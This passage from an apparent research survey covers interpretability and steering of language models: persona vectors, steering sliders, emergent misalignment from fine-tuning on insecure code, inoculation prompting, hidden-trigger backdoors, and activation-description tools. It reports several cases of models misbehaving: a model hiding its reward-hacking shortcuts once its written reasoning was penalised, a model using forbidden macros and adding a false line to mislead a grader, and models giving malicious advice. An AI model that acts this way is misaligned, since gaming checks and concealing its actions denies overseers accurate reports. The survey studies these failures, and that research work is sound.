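The subject of the conversation may explain this. The empathy direction comes from contrasting compassionate replies with detached, factual ones, so a practical question might lower the score because it calls for facts. Two other cases fit this idea. One participant's chatbot started with an empathy score of 0.08, which fell to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings. Another participant's chatbot averaged −0.46 over nine questions on topics from national politics to the participant's own savings. However, the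 first of these participants also found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" from its replies alone, so in that case the score and the text agreed.

For models that make decisions, wording and trait scores may both be unreliable guides. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had a small Qwen model play games involving money while adding steering vectors to its activations. In one game, the model received $100 and chose how much to give away. Adding a vector for altruism raised its average gift from about $15 to as much as $55.

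A vector for forgiveness worked less well. In a game with a partner who had previously betrayed it, the model talked more about rebuilding confidence, and a judge model rated its answers as more forgiving, but it sent the partner less money. The model's forgiveness score at that layer was misleading too, because adding the vector raises the score by moving the activations along the same direction.

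A fairer test of a display would therefore check participants' answers against a source other than the display. Participants could predict whether a supportive chatbot will endorse a reckless plan, and independent readers could judge whether it did. A third group could see ratings from another model that had read only the conversation. If that group predicted as well as the group that saw trait scores, the benefit would come from having a display rather than from reading the model's activations.

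### Sliders that change activations

Two newer studies gave people controls as well as information. In *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), fourteen people planned gifts, trips and meals with four versions of a chatbot. The first responded only to prompts. The second had a slider that set the strength of a steering vector, for example one running from budget to luxury. The third set the strength by asking users to choose between pairs of replies before the conversation, and the fourth adjusted it according to how satisfied users seemed.

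Participants had rated their own preferences beforehand, which gave the researchers a target that did not depend on the model's activations. To measure whether a reply leaned towards luxury, they compared it with Yelp reviews of expensive and cheap businesses:

lean = similarity to reviews of expensive places − similarity to reviews of cheap places

The correlation between people's stated preferences and the replies' lean was 0.59 with the pairs of replies, 0.46 with the slider, 0.26 with the chatbot that adjusted itself, and 0.11 with prompts alone. This is some of the most direct evidence that acting on activations can help people get what they want.

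The result for the pairs of replies is puzzling, though, because the strength this method set was almost unrelated to how the replies leaned (r = 0.04). One participant's calibration settled firmly on cheap gifts, so they kept asking the chatbot for more luxurious ones. Prompting must therefore have produced some of the good match with people's preferences.

The slider also had the advantage of showing people which preference they could adjust, while people using only prompts had to think of mentioning their budget. Participants did not report significantly more satisfaction or control with any of the three steering methods than with prompts alone. The slider shows the user's chosen setting, not a reading of what the model represents, so the study tests controlling the model's internals more than seeing them.

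*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses a model's internals to choose which sliders to offer. It generates thirty replies to the same request and averages the activations over each reply. It then uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which these averages differ most. A second model compares replies from the two ends of each direction and names the slider. For an urgent message to colleagues, the sliders were urgency, formality and directness.

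Sixteen people revised short texts with these sliders and with ordinary prompts. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.7 minutes with prompts, and their median effort rating was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with prompts. They rated their success at 6 out of 7 with both. Nine felt more in control with the sliders and seven with prompts, and they split evenly over which they would choose for their own writing. The sliders made steering easier, but there is no sign that they produced better texts, and no independent reader judged them.

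The study also supports Hewitt and colleagues' argument that people lack words for some of what they want. Fifteen of the sixteen participants said they would not have thought to ask for the changes the sliders offered. One wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable, found a slider labelled "Dissonance", and said, "I couldn't think of how to describe it, but I like that slider."

Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they cannot say how much of the benefit came from finding the sliders in the model's activations and how much from having sliders at all. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared the names of these sliders with names that a commercial chat model had suggested from the request alone. They found 81% of the names from activations useful, compared with 84% of the chat model's. The names from activations were more often both useful and unexpected, at 29% compared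 with 17%. This modest advantage concerns only the names, since nobody in the follow-up moved a slider.

### Sliders that leave activations alone

Sliders can work without acting on activations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, built a system that turns words in a user's prompt into controls. "Funny" becomes a slider, and "3 paragraphs" becomes a number to raise or lower. When the user moves a slider, the system changes the probabilities of the next tokens as the model writes. It can also highlight the parts of the text that each control influenced, so users get some insight into the result without having to interpret activations.

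Twelve people used this system's sliders and ordinary prompts to produce texts with specified qualities. They came closer to the targets with the sliders and found the system more controllable and transparent than prompting. In separate technical tests, changing the probabilities also gave stronger and more accurate control than writing the desired strength into the prompt.

An even simpler slider can work through the prompt. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), sixty people adjusted a chatbot's personality on five-point sliders, and the system added the settings to the prompt with each message. Some participants used the chatbot to talk through a stressful period, as users of the supportive chatbot might. A company could offer such sliders with a closed commercial model whose activations it cannot access.

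None of these studies gave people the same slider while varying how it steered the model. The builder of the supportive chatbot could do this with a warmth slider that adds a steering vector for some users and rewrites the prompt for others, without telling them which version they have. Independent readers could then compare the two groups' replies for warmth and flattery.

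## Do examples settle what a model learns?

Independent readers can only judge the replies they see. The builder of the supportive chatbot also needs some idea of how the model will answer messages that nobody has tried, and the training examples may not settle that. Many different rules can fit the same examples, so a model can match every one of them and still behave badly elsewhere. (A rule here means whatever the trained weights do, not a written instruction.)

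People who hold the specification view expect better examples to rule out the unwanted rules, while those who hold the understanding view think someone has to look inside the model to find out which rule it learned, and perhaps to change it.

### Two rules for the same four replies

Suppose the builder fine-tunes the chatbot on replies to four people who describe their plans.

| Plan | Tone of the message | Wanted reply |
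|---|---|---|
| Train as a nurse while working part time | Calm | Encourage |
| Share a flat with a sister to save on rent | Calm | Encourage |
| Resign tomorrow and open a restaurant | Excited | Urge caution |
| Put all savings into one company's shares | Excited | Urge caution |

The builder wants the model to urge caution about risky plans, but a model that urged caution whenever a message sounded excited would give the same four replies. If each rule gives every wanted reply a probability of 0.9, the training loss is −4 × log 0.9, or about 0.42, for both rules, so the data don't favor either. If a user calmly explains that they have stopped taking their heart medication, however, the risk rule leads to a warning, while the tone rule leads to encouragement.

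The builder can distinguish these rules by adding the medication message to the training data with a cautious reply. If the tone rule gives that reply a probability of 0.1, its loss rises to 2.72, while the risk rule's loss rises to 0.53. But a model that urged caution about money and health and encouraged everything else would also fit all five examples. It would encourage someone who planned to confront a violent former partner alone.

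More examples narrow down the rules a model could learn, but they don't single one out. If messages differ in ten yes-or-no features, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of message. A hundred examples, each of a different kind, fix the replies to those kinds and leave the other 924 open. If each kind can get one of two replies, 2⁹²⁴ rules still fit the examples perfectly.

Nearly all of those rules are absurd, and training does not select among them at random. The models fine-tuned only on poems did not learn the rule "always answer in verse", although it fitted the data perfectly. A model's earlier training usually helps the developer in this way.

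### From insecure code to bank robbery

In the best-known failure, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The examples fitted both a narrow rule, to write insecure code, and a broad one, to behave like a malicious assistant.

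Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found it in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong ones. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money.

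Training on correct answers or secure code did not produce this change, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded a model for producing wrong answers instead of giving it wrong answers to copy.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained a Llama model with eight billion weights on wrong financial advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found almost the same rise, to 40.7%, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Steering that model towards honesty at run time lowered the rate only to between 20% and 25%. Changing activations can even cause the problem, according to the title of *Activation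 Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

Context can matter more than the answers themselves. When the requests gave an educational reason for wanting insecure code, the same kind of training caused much less misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some misalignment, though a check of the data for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. They suspect that the model associates the odd answers with bad intent.

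The warmth training described earlier may be a milder case. Replies with warm wording and accurate facts fit both "be warm" and "please the user", but these rules lead to different replies when the user is wrong.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Like examples, rewards and penalties can fail to determine which rule a model learns. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of them learn *reward hacking*, getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For instance, a coding model might alter a test so that its faulty program passes.

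In one Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

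If the signs of hacking track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, it took 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The penalty had mostly taught the model to keep quiet about its shortcuts. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was a small run and not part of any production model.

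The episode is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Training on internals could carry a similar risk. If the builder of the supportive chatbot penalised a high flattery score, the model might learn to flatter people in ways the score missed.

### Instructions that change the lesson

The milder results with educational code suggest an easy remedy. If giving a reason for bad code can stop a model from learning a broad lesson, developers can add a similar explanation to other training data. This method is called *inoculation prompting*. Africa and Holmes adapted it by replacing the added instruction with a learned word.

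Tan and colleagues first tested this on two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples had no added instruction, the model learned both habits and also used them in answering unrelated requests. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

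Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the weights less. Suppose the model gives the first word of a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, or 0.95 if told to speak Spanish. The loss for that word is −log 0.01, or 4.61, without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Capitals remain just as surprising as before, so training still makes the model more likely to use them.

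To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. The instruction had to describe the problem. One that called the model a writer of code, without mentioning errors, did not help.

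The method has some odd weaknesses. Instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that mentioned only evil, which would have been hard to predict. The instruction about Spanish also made GPT-4.1 somewhat worse at learning to write in capitals. A short system prompt about writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in the trained model, so the model had still learned some of the unwanted behavior.

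Developers can also stop training sooner. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested models repeatedly while they learned to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In 71% of cases, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment altogether and kept at least 90% of task performance.

Better examples can also correct a model that bad examples have already misaligned. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from insecure code and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than training on secure code did. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above normal levels when this retraining ended.

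A builder can't assume that a large majority of good examples will outweigh bad ones mixed in from the start. Training on health advice made the model misaligned when only a quarter of the answers were wrong. Training on code produced mild misalignment when three quarters of the examples were insecure.

### Finding the broad rule inside the model

None of these remedies explains why a model trained on bad code would recommend robbing a bank. Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in GPT-4o's activations, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after training it on wrong answers, and selected the thousand features whose activity rose most. They then used each feature as a steering vector. Ten features produced the most misalignment in the original model, and turning them down reduced misalignment in the misaligned models.

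The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. An unpleasant character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character reduces the training loss, and it also brings out the character's other habits.

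This explanation is better than any the training examples alone could have given. But the models' outputs also contained a clue. Some reasoning models that had learned to give wrong answers referred to taking on a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

### Acting on internals during training

Once researchers have a direction for an unwanted trait, they can use it to influence what the model learns. For example, they can screen training data with Anthropic's *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits. They compute a trait score for each training reply and examine those with high scores, which might reveal flattery that a reader had taken for kindness.

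A second use is *preventative steering*, which adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. Suppose the training replies require a flattery score of 3 and the model's usual score is 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 3 on its own. If the vector already supplies the 3, training puts little pressure on the weights to raise the score, so it returns to about 0 when the researchers remove the vector. Inoculation prompting works in much the same way, but supplies the trait through a sentence in the prompt.

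*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. It removes the unwanted direction from the activations while the model trains:

new activation = activation − (activation · direction) / (direction · direction) × direction

With the direction (1, 0, −2) from the earlier example, the activation (1.5, 4, 2) becomes (2, 4, 1), which has a trait score of 0. The model then has to reduce its loss without using that concept, which favours rules that don't depend on it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* finds that this balances safety and learning the task better than stopping early does, but notes that each model needs its own interpretability work.

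Ustaomeroglu and Qu leave the activations alone and change the training goal. They used a procedure similar to that of Wang and colleagues to find 20 features that control misalignment. While fine-tuning a new copy of the model, they penalised any of these features that moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is:

penalty = max(0, feature now − feature in original model)²

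A feature that rises from 2 to 5 adds 9 to the penalty, and one that falls from 2 to 1 adds nothing. The researchers multiply the total penalty by a chosen strength and add the result to the ordinary loss.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned after training on wrong financial advice. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A much stronger one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Freezing every layer after the penalized one as well improved this tradeoff. Features found using financial advice worked in six other subjects too. Averaged over those six, a fairly strong penalty reduced misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by 4%. The test was demanding because the model had to learn to give bad advice in one subject and nowhere else.

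The researchers compared their penalty with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, steering at run time, and a general penalty for drifting away from the original model. Theirs prevented more misalignment at the same level of performance on the intended task. This result is some of the best evidence that knowing a model's internals can improve training, although the researchers were testing their own method.

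But the misalignment returned with longer training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the trained model's activations at the penalised layer with those of the original model during each answer, the misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. They searched again and found other features there that could produce the same behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. Training had bypassed the first penalty, much as it had bypassed the penalty on the reasoning of Google's model.

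### Choosing what to learn from each example

Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, wants to give developers this kind of choice over everything a model learns. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* calls this approach *intentional design* and gives the example of a model trained on maths answers written in the style of a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate.

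Goodfire estimates how much a training example would affect each feature of a sparse autoencoder:

effect = average over tokens of (feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient))

The gradient here measures how small changes in the activations affect the loss. The result is a list of labelled features, some about maths, some about pirates and some about incidental habits such as starting sentences with "So". A developer, or another model following written principles, could then keep the maths and reject the pirate talk.

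According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work because the model learns the same thing another way. This is consistent with Ustaomeroglu and Qu's longer training runs. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid the problem. It also reports success with running a hallucination probe on a frozen copy of the model and using the result as a reward. The model in training can't change that result by rearranging its own activations, because the probe never reads them, but it can still do so by changing its text.

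Goodfire acknowledges that its techniques mostly handle fairly simple behaviours so far, and that developers could fix the pirate example by training on pairs of answers with and without pirate talk. But it argues that developers can't prepare such pairs for every unintended lesson in a large data set. That is reasonable. Goodfire also predicts that intentional design will resemble the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering, but this is a company's hope for its own product.

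### Failures that tests can miss

A defender of the specification view can reply that people noticed all these failures by looking at outputs. Betley and colleagues asked their model questions. Google compared its model's solutions with the model's written reasoning. Better data, an extra instruction or a shorter training run then prevented or repaired much of the emergent misalignment, and none of these fixes required reading activations. This reply is strong for failures that people already know about. Even the methods that act on internals relied on output tests to identify which features to change.

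The case for relying on examples is less convincing for failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a chatbot encourages a dangerous plan in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations would have about a 90% chance of missing this failure (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A 95% chance of finding it would require about 30,000 test conversations, assuming they resembled what users write. If the chatbot had a million conversations a day, it would encourage a dangerous plan in about 100 of them.

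Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* cites the sycophantic update to GPT-4o as a problem that became clear only from users' reports, even though OpenAI had tested the model before release. But expert testers had already raised vague concerns after reading the model's outputs, which weakens the example. Goodfire thinks better tools could have traced those concerns to a specific change in the model. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that they would have.

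Hidden triggers are harder to catch with output tests. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, where the request contained a special string of characters, and 6,000 examples of secure code, where it didn't. The model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and normal ones otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the string would probably have found nothing wrong. An inoculation instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" largely prevented the misaligned answers. Developers could write such an instruction without knowing the string, as long as they suspected that there was one.

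Internals can sometimes give an earlier warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad answers into good data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad answers, while the models still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. This doesn't prove that those models would ever have misbehaved. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems gives stronger evidence. It also scored 0% on that test and had a more active toxic persona feature, but other tests found it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature was a sign of a real problem that the main test had missed, although it took more output tests to identify the problem.

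Wang and colleagues admit that their task was fairly easy because they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. They partly addressed this by ranking the features again without the test questions, using only the change in activity on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three of the sarcasm features still ranked in the top hundred out of 2.1 million. Someone reading those hundred features might have thought to test for malice before seeing any malicious answers.

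The builder of the supportive chatbot could do something similar after training on warm replies. If a feature related to flattery had become more active, the builder could write new examples of warm replies that disagree with the user, then train and test again. But this requires access to the model's activations and a sparse autoencoder trained on them.

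## How much of a model's inside can be read, and how reliably?

If a feature labelled "flattery" becomes more active after training, the builder of the supportive chatbot will look for flattering replies, which is the wrong problem if the feature really responds to exclamation marks. Internals can serve as a channel between people and models only if what people read from them is true and they can understand it. A reader can't make sense of a list of several thousand activations, even though it is accurate, and a fluent summary of the list may be false.

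### A change of plan at the laboratories

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have turned away from seeking a complete account of how models work. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could try to solve directly. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised safety tests had influenced him.

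Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly tried to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these work together. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

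Both teams are still trying to read models' internals. Lindsey argues that the need to do so is growing, partly because Anthropic has to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what led a model to act, which its output may not show.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the outlook for a fuller account of models' internals is much better than researchers had feared. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, the individual units in its feed-forward steps. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many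 neurons that appear to mix unrelated jobs turn out to have related ones, such as a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

These figures are preliminary and depend on how many of a neuron's weak activations the researcher counts. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for their closed models, though some probably do. Knowing what each neuron does would also not explain how the neurons combine to produce a reply.

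### Why features split and labels mislead

Many researchers have studied sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They choose how many features the autoencoder can use, and as this *dictionary* grows, general features tend to split into narrower ones. The usual training loss shows why:

loss = |activation − rebuilt activation|² + λ × sum of feature strengths

The second term discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Suppose that praise for someone's plan produces the activation (4, 3) and praise for their looks produces (4, −3). The 4 that they share represents flattery in general. If λ is 0.1, three possible dictionaries give these losses for each activation:

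| Features in the dictionary | Strengths used | Rebuilding error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery (1, 0) | 4 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Flattery (1, 0), plans (0, 1), looks (0, −1) | 4 and 3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Praise for plans (0.8, 0.6), praise for looks (0.8, −0.6) | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the autoencoder has room for only one feature, it learns flattery in general. With more room, it does best with two narrow features instead, one for praise of plans and one for praise of looks, so a builder who monitored only the first would miss praise of looks. A general feature can also remain but be inactive wherever a narrower feature takes over, which researchers call *feature absorption*. A feature correctly labelled "flattery" in most conversations could therefore be inactive in the one about the restaurant.

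Labels add another source of error. An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software that uses language models to write the labels and help score them. A common test is whether a label predicts where the feature will be active. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can pass this test by describing something that merely occurs alongside what the feature tracks.

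Suppose 90 of the 100 flattering replies in a test contain an exclamation mark, but only 5 of the 100 candid replies do. A feature that responds only to exclamation marks would match the label "flattery" in 185 of the 200 cases. If the builder then trained the chatbot to use few exclamation marks, the feature would miss nearly all of the chatbot's flattery.

The features may also leave out much of what the model uses. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate concerns the autoencoders of 2024.

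### Putting activations into words

Another approach is to train a language model, such as an *activation oracle*, to describe activations in words by answering questions about them. *LatentQA* introduced a way to train such a model on activations paired with questions and answers. True answers are hard to find because nobody knows everything an activation represents. Researchers therefore give the model being studied an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and take activations from the conversation. They then train the oracle on questions whose answers follow from the instruction, and hope that it will also answer correctly when nobody knows the answer.

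An oracle can guess from the question instead of reading the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that simple rewording could shift their own oracles' scores by about 10%. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one of these oracles made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

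Their main method, the *natural language autoencoder*, does not need a question. It uses two modified copies of the model that the researchers want to read. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation:

error = average of |activation − rebuilt activation|²

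share recovered = 1 − error / error from always guessing the average activation

If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.2, the share recovered is 75%.

This goal doesn't require the description to be in readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write the summaries by imagining what a model reading the text would be "thinking about". The share recovered was then about 30% to 40%. Next, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded descriptions for helping the reconstructor and penalized them for drifting from the original style, and the share rose to between 60% and 80%.

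### Testing what the descriptions reveal

The researchers checked some descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" instead, then rebuilt an activation from each of the original and edited descriptions. They added the difference between the two to the model's activations as a steering vector. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as its rhyme only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

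An early version of Opus 4.6 provided a more practical test. It sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and before any plausible clue in the message. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Reading the model's internals had helped them find a fault in the examples used to show it what to do.

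Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tested whether an AI auditor could find a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which produced odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for separate habits, including the chocolate, but none for the motive connecting those habits.

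Descriptions can also reveal things that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of four to eight activations than when given the text itself.

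This is some of the most direct evidence that people can learn more from a model's internals than from its answers. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it had only the text, so such descriptions may add less with a more capable model.

Explaining a model's choices is harder. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance did not improve after the first 100 training steps, even when the verbalizer received activations from more layers and earlier words. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. The user with the restaurant plan needs this kind of information to know whether the chatbot would have praised the plan if their message had sounded less excited.

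### Descriptions with invented details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. For example, one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a description from an autoencoder for Qwen called him Kristopher Ellis and then gave two other versions of his name.

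Despite these figures, the descriptions evidently contain a lot of real information. Using only the descriptions, another model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. Some unsupported claims may also be true. For example, a correct report that a model plans to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word has not appeared yet. However, a reader cannot tell which details in a description to believe.

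Šekrst and Geld offer a good explanation: the reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activation, and a false one can do that. If the verbalizer always wrote "Kristopher Ellis" when a text revealed a singer's real name, the reconstructor could learn what the phrase meant and rebuild the activation well. A reader who didn't know what the phrase stood for would believe it was the singer's real name.

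The training can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The reconstructor has to give a single answer of length 1, and its smallest possible average error is:

error = 2 − 2 × length of the average activation

The four activations average (0, 0), so the error is 2. A description that correctly rules out the last two leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which also average (0, 0). The error is still 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task to removing noise from a noisy copy of the activation, which rewards such a description. In three models, this limited the growth in invented claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information.

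Findings differ on whether the original training leads to more invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy during the last 50 training steps, but the descriptions became vague when they used the reward throughout training.

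Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, and look for other evidence. Even a consistent theme can be hard to interpret. The descriptions showed signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test on 26% of problems in one coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations differ between the two settings, but argue that the difference could be a response to artificial wording or familiar formatting rather than a belief about being tested.

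The computation required also limits what people can read. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 200-token reply takes about 100,000. Simpler tools need less computation but return single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that uses a single matrix per layer to read out the concepts represented in that layer. Their latest version filters out many poor readings.

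### Reading what the model writes

A model's written reasoning can be read without access to its activations. If the builder of the supportive chatbot can see this text, they may find a sentence such as "the user is excited, so I should praise the plan". The text can be especially informative for difficult problems, because a model has a fixed number of layers for each token and has to write down intermediate results if a calculation is too long to finish within them.

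But a model's written output may leave out what matters. During training, Claude Mythos Preview received a task with an instruction not to use macros, which are small automated procedures. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. In descriptions of its activations, the line appeared as a trick to mislead a grader, but its written output did not mention this. In the training run that Google described in its 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, a penalty taught a model to write less about its shortcuts while still taking them.

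The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that written reasoning is becoming less informative because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

That strengthens the case for reading internals, although they can reveal less than the model's written reasoning. When Opus 4.6 was given an opportunity to blackmail an engineer in a test, its written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test more often than the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers described activations at only 50 tokens in each response of several thousand, but even the descriptions for tokens next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

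### Models built to be readable

All these tools are meant to read models that nobody designed to be readable. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes building models with *checkpoints*, intermediate results that people can understand and change before the model produces its output. The later steps have to use each checkpoint, so changing one changes what follows. In Yang's example, a system that handles refund requests states the refund amount as a separate step, so a company can correct the amount before the system acts.

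A *concept bottleneck model* has one such checkpoint. A network first converts its input into scores for a list of concepts that people have chosen, and the model computes its answer from those scores. Suppose the supportive chatbot chose between encouragement and caution with this rule:

caution = 0.8 × risk + 0.2 × uncertainty

If the network gave the restaurant plan a risk of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the caution score would be 0.26. A user who saw the risk score could raise it to 0.9, which would raise the caution score to 0.82. The user would know how the change affected the caution score, because the rule uses only risk and uncertainty, but would not know why the network had rated the risk so low.

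This is a stronger guarantee than a label on a sparse autoencoder feature, but it has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and the risk score would be little help to a user whose real concern was loneliness. Yang says existing concept bottleneck models are usually limited to simple matching within one subject. Yang also wants several checkpoints, because one would not be enough to trace an error through a long calculation.

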